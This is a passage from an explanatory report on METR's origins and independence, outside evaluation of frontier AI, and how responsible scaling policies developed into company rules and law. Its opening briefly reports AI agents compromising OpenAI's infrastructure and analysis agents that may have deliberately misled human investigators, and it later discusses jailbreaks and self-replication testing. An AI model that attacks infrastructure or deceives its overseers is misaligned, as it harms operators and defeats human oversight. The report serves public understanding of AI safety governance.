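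Some important questions were outside the investigation's scope, including OpenAI's planned fixes and a later episode in which agents compromised the company's own infrastructure. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught several of the model's errors and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. Their broad account is probably right, because they spot-checked the analysis and had the original messages, but their interpretation of particular agents' motives is less certain.

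METR's approach to risk assessment, published in October 2026, requires that METR be free to disclose that a company redacted information from a report, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redactions. This improved on some earlier terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication altogether. Anthropic made no redactions in that case, and METR expected different terms in future.

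The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The benchmark figure behind the estimate was 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

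Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed the redactions at the top and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the findings as a sign that AI might be less than a year from fully automating its own improvement. That conclusion relies heavily on an estimate with a wide range, and the evidence for the estimate is mostly hidden. Readers know that outsiders saw the evidence and what those outsiders concluded, but they can't check the reasoning.

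### Did ARC start the practice?

The claim that ARC Evals pioneered outside testing of leading models for the ability to act and survive on their own holds up much better than the claim that it pioneered outside testing of AI in general. In 2018, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The companies' own testing also has separate roots. Anthropic published a large study of attempts to make its models misbehave in August 2022, and OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4, an effort in which ARC was one participant.

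How much later groups owe to ARC varies. Apollo Research, a London evaluator that focuses on deception by AI systems, launched in May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 results came out. ARC's example may have helped it find funders and a market, but its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, came from academic machine learning and the research group Epoch AI, and deception was already an established worry.

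The link to the British government is firmer. Its AI taskforce, announced in April 2023, named ARC Evals as a partner that September and cited its work on GPT-4 and Claude. That November, the taskforce became what is now the AI Security Institute. The institute has since influenced METR too, which now runs its tests on Inspect, software that the institute built. CAISI's clearest link is Christiano, but it already existed when he joined. Christiano was also one of many co-authors on a Google DeepMind paper from May 2023 that argued for testing models for extreme risks.

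Both governments were responding to sudden public interest in AI after ChatGPT, and would very likely have set up testing bodies without ARC. ARC probably influenced what they tested for, because it had a worked example of how to test a model's ability to replicate itself when few others did. METR still provides technical help to the European AI Office.

### How independent is METR?

Companies decide whether METR gets access, what it sees and often what it can publish. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with them. In the Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and worried that treating them harshly might discourage them from inviting outsiders again. It said these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

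There are personal ties too. Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, is married to Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two weeks after the report came out. No public evidence suggests that this affected the findings, which were unflattering to OpenAI, but auditors in most industries would try to avoid the situation. When the evaluation team began at ARC, Open Philanthropy was funding ARC, and Holden Karnofsky, the husband of Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, co-ran Open Philanthropy. METR's technical staff now includes Joe Benton, who previously worked at Anthropic, and Rif A. Saurous, who previously worked at Google.

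METR protects its independence mainly through its funding rules. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and its policy is to disclose conflicts of interest that it can't remove. Most of its funding comes from donations, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. That money matters for independence because, as Barnes has explained, METR has to compete with AI companies for researchers, whose pay has soared.

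METR does accept free use of the companies' models, worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. This creates a smaller conflict of interest than a fee would, since METR can't spend it on salaries, but a company could still withdraw it. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) instead says that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work, as in established industries. Paid evaluation may be easier to expand, but it gives evaluators a direct financial reason to please the companies they examine.

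METR's record is some evidence that its rules work. In May 2026 METR said that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised, among other things, the report's use of a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access later that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) then agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to keep its access would probably have written a milder review. However, readers see only the engagements that companies agreed to, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

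Even an evaluator with full access and no ties to the industry would, for now, have to rely heavily on its own judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that it is premature to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to check and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

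## Responsible scaling policies: from proposal to company rules and law

Finding a dangerous capability in a model only helps if the developer acts on it. Until September 2023, no leading AI company had published rules for how it would respond. ARC Evals proposed that companies write these rules in advance, in a responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP states which dangerous capabilities a company can handle safely and what it will do if a model's capabilities go beyond those.

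### The proposal

ARC Evals explained the idea on 26 September 2023, in a post now listed as METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. It said a good policy should have five components. *Limits* are the observations that would indicate it is unsafe to keep building more capable models. *Protections* are the safeguards needed to contain catastrophic risks. *Evaluation* is the procedure for catching early signs that a model is nearing a limit. *Response* is what the company will do, including pausing, if a model passes a limit before the protections are ready. *Accountability* covers how staff and outsiders can tell whether the company is following the policy, and how the company may change it.

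Suppose the danger is that a model could coach a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The company might set the limit at a model that gives untrained people useful step-by-step help with the laboratory work. Its protections would have to stop all users, including its own employees, from getting that help. They would also have to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. The company would have to test new models often enough to notice when they were getting close to the limit. If a model reached the limit and the company couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model even from its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and stop developing further models with this ability until its security was good enough. Outsiders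 would need enough information to notice if the company failed to take these steps.

ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops only where danger appears. But ARC Evals admitted that nobody could be sure of building tests that catch the warning signs without constant false alarms.

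Another problem is that careful companies might stop while careless ones carry on. ARC Evals suggested that a policy could include a clause letting a company continue if it thought the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and it had tried every alternative, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe.

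ARC Evals expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month after publication, it reworded its statement on this because some readers worried that it would seem to be offering RSPs in place of regulation or an immediate global pause, if one were achievable. It now wrote that it didn't intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

### Who came up with it

Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals' post, but the influence ran mostly from ARC Evals to Anthropic. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework and inspiring its own approach. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls working with the ARC Evals team in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. ARC Evals credited Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design", and Karnofsky and Chris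 Painter with help on framing and language.

Christiano's part in responsible scaling policies is much better documented than his part in government work, but he didn't invent the ideas behind the policies. Many people were already interested in testing models for dangerous capabilities, and ARC Evals said it was indebted to the large number of people who had worked on similar ideas. Anthropic also had to turn the outline into rules that a company could follow, which it did with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

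Karnofsky worked on both the original idea and its largest revision. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy, and led the 2026 rewrite that removed the commitment to pause.

### From one company to twelve, and into law

OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) says that its own policy encouraged both. At a summit in Seoul, also in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

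By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. METR's comparison of company policies, updated in December 2025, also covers 12 companies. It lists capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting, and accountability among the policies' common elements. Other companies also adopted versions of the clause about competitors. In 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google DeepMind said its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

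The British technology secretary and a California state senator had already discussed responsible scaling by the time ARC Evals published its post, which cited them both. Three sets of rules now call for companies to write such frameworks, and Williams and Freund describe the company policies as a foundation for all three.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests for them and applies safeguards. The law therefore keeps the proposal's limits, protections, evaluation and accountability components, but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. It mostly drops the response component, since a company must explain how its risk assessments affect decisions to deploy,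 but the law does not set a point at which it has to stop.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act keeps the same four components in much the same form.

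The EU's Code of Practice retains all five elements of the proposal. Signatories define tiers of risk, decide in advance which risks are acceptable, and agree to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. Signing is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign have to show compliance another way. The code's main weakness is that each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

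Karnofsky thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require practices that AI companies already follow than ones no company has adopted. If so, company policies set a minimum for regulation but may also limit how ambitious it can be.

### Would a company really stop?

The proposal started an argument within AI safety in October 2023. Siméon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, called RSPs "risk management done wrong". In ordinary risk management, an organization decides how much risk is acceptable and then estimates whether an activity exceeds it, whereas RSPs named worrying capabilities without estimating the probability of harm. People who wanted an immediate pause feared that RSPs would make continued development look responsible and give governments a reason to wait.

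Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that RSPs were "pauses done right", because they tied a pause to evidence and set out how companies could end it. Christiano's defence was more modest. He accepted that a lasting, well-enforced global pause would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs. But he thought such a pause would be costly and hard to achieve, and that RSPs could get much of the benefit with support from people who would never back a pause.

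Anthropic's policy is the best test of who was right, because it is the oldest and the company has described its problems in some detail. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made many of the requirements less specific. It also downgraded the danger that ARC Evals had been set up to test for, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. In the first version, this ability triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

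Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a much more ordinary situation.

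In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, mainly because of concerns about chemical and biological weapons. It could no longer make a good case that its model's risk was low, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Nine months later, after funding a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The models passed most of the quick tests, and by the time the slower studies finished, Anthropic had more powerful models. ARC Evals had assumed that evaluations would show fairly clearly when a model crossed a capability threshold, but for biology, at least, the results were unclear over a wide range of capabilities. This supports part of Campos's criticism, although a policy based on probabilities would have needed the same missing evidence.

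To meet its policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related material. Karnofsky believes the company's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) without something like an RSP. Screening needs sustained work from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made them cooperate. A critic who commented on Karnofsky's post guessed that people can still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' effort, which would hardly delay a serious attacker. This is weak evidence against a real improvement, since the commenter admitted to having thought about the question for only about five hours, but a more resistant model can still be jailbroken.

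The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky credits the policy with building up Anthropic's security capacity, but worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements. In the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological risk comes mainly from large numbers of people getting around the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. That may be correct, but because Anthropic can redefine a standard just as it comes due, the policy puts less pressure on the company than it appears to.

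### Dropping the commitment to pause

The next level, ASL-4, was much harder to meet. Anthropic had left it largely undefined, but people generally understood it to include protecting model weights against state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities requiring ASL-4 within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

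Anthropic's policy would have required a very damaging slowdown if the company declared that a model had crossed the line, so Karnofsky says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the model hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. But a harsher penalty for finding a danger gives a company more incentive not to find it, which is a serious flaw in any policy where the company evaluates its own models. Karnofsky took this as a reason to remove the penalty, though it is at least as good a reason to have an outsider do the evaluation.

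Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the higher requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

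The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Security that can withstand state attackers and strong arguments that advanced models are safe are now mostly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similarly advanced model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither condition looks likely to be met soon, since the leading companies are close together in capability and know little about one another's safeguards.

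In place of the old commitment, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the case that its models won't cause a catastrophe through misalignment into eight claims, which makes it easier for a reviewer to say where the argument fails. But Anthropic has to get an outside review only if a report both covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. It has also invited some reviews that weren't required, including METR's.

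Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They still saw a real loss, because a company that stopped work would alarm people, and publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable while releasing the model anyway probably wouldn't get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

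### Was it a broken promise?

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always said so. He regrets that the original policy gave such a strong impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and he holds the company responsible for that impression. He also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs.

The critic who commented on his post replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had told the critic to hold Anthropic to its thresholds. When the critic predicted that Anthropic would change its ASL-4 security requirements before it had to meet them, almost every employee who heard the prediction dismissed it.

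The company's own documents mostly support the critic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 describes the old policy as a commitment to reduce risk to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Because of the escape clause, Anthropic probably complied with the policy as written. But readers had to find a footnote to learn how conditional the commitment was, and the company did little to correct people who took the main text at face value.

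On the central question of 2023, the sceptics were right that a company would not bind itself to stop once stopping looked expensive. Hubinger's description of RSPs as pauses has held up poorly. Christiano's claim that they would win broader support than a pause, and ARC Evals' hope that they would be practice for regulation, have held up better. It is much harder to judge whether RSPs also drew effort away from a campaign for a pause. Karnofsky thinks the prospects for strict regulation peaked around the time of the proposal. If so, there may have been a brief opportunity for something stronger, but nobody knows whether a campaign could have used it.

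### After version 3

Anthropic then made four smaller revisions to its policy by July 2026. One made explicit that the company could still choose to pause when the policy didn't require it. Another let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November.

The public goals have had some success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in October, almost three months early. The system was meant to match the combined efforts of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. This fits Karnofsky's view that companies work harder towards targets they can reach, although Anthropic both set the target and judged the result.

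On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, the point at which AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. According to Karnofsky, crossing the closest equivalent in the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold calls for more security research, closer monitoring of AI development inside the company, and reports on both. It is less clear whether it also triggers the mandatory outside review, which depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold.

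On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had nevertheless delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence that a short delay may do less commercial damage than companies fear.

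The delay shows that a company can slow down without a rule requiring it. It is far shorter than the pause of perhaps years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require, and Anthropic's management can end it at any time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for legislation to limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. He suggested making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. That would be much narrower than the response ARC Evals proposed, but it would also bind Anthropic's American competitors.
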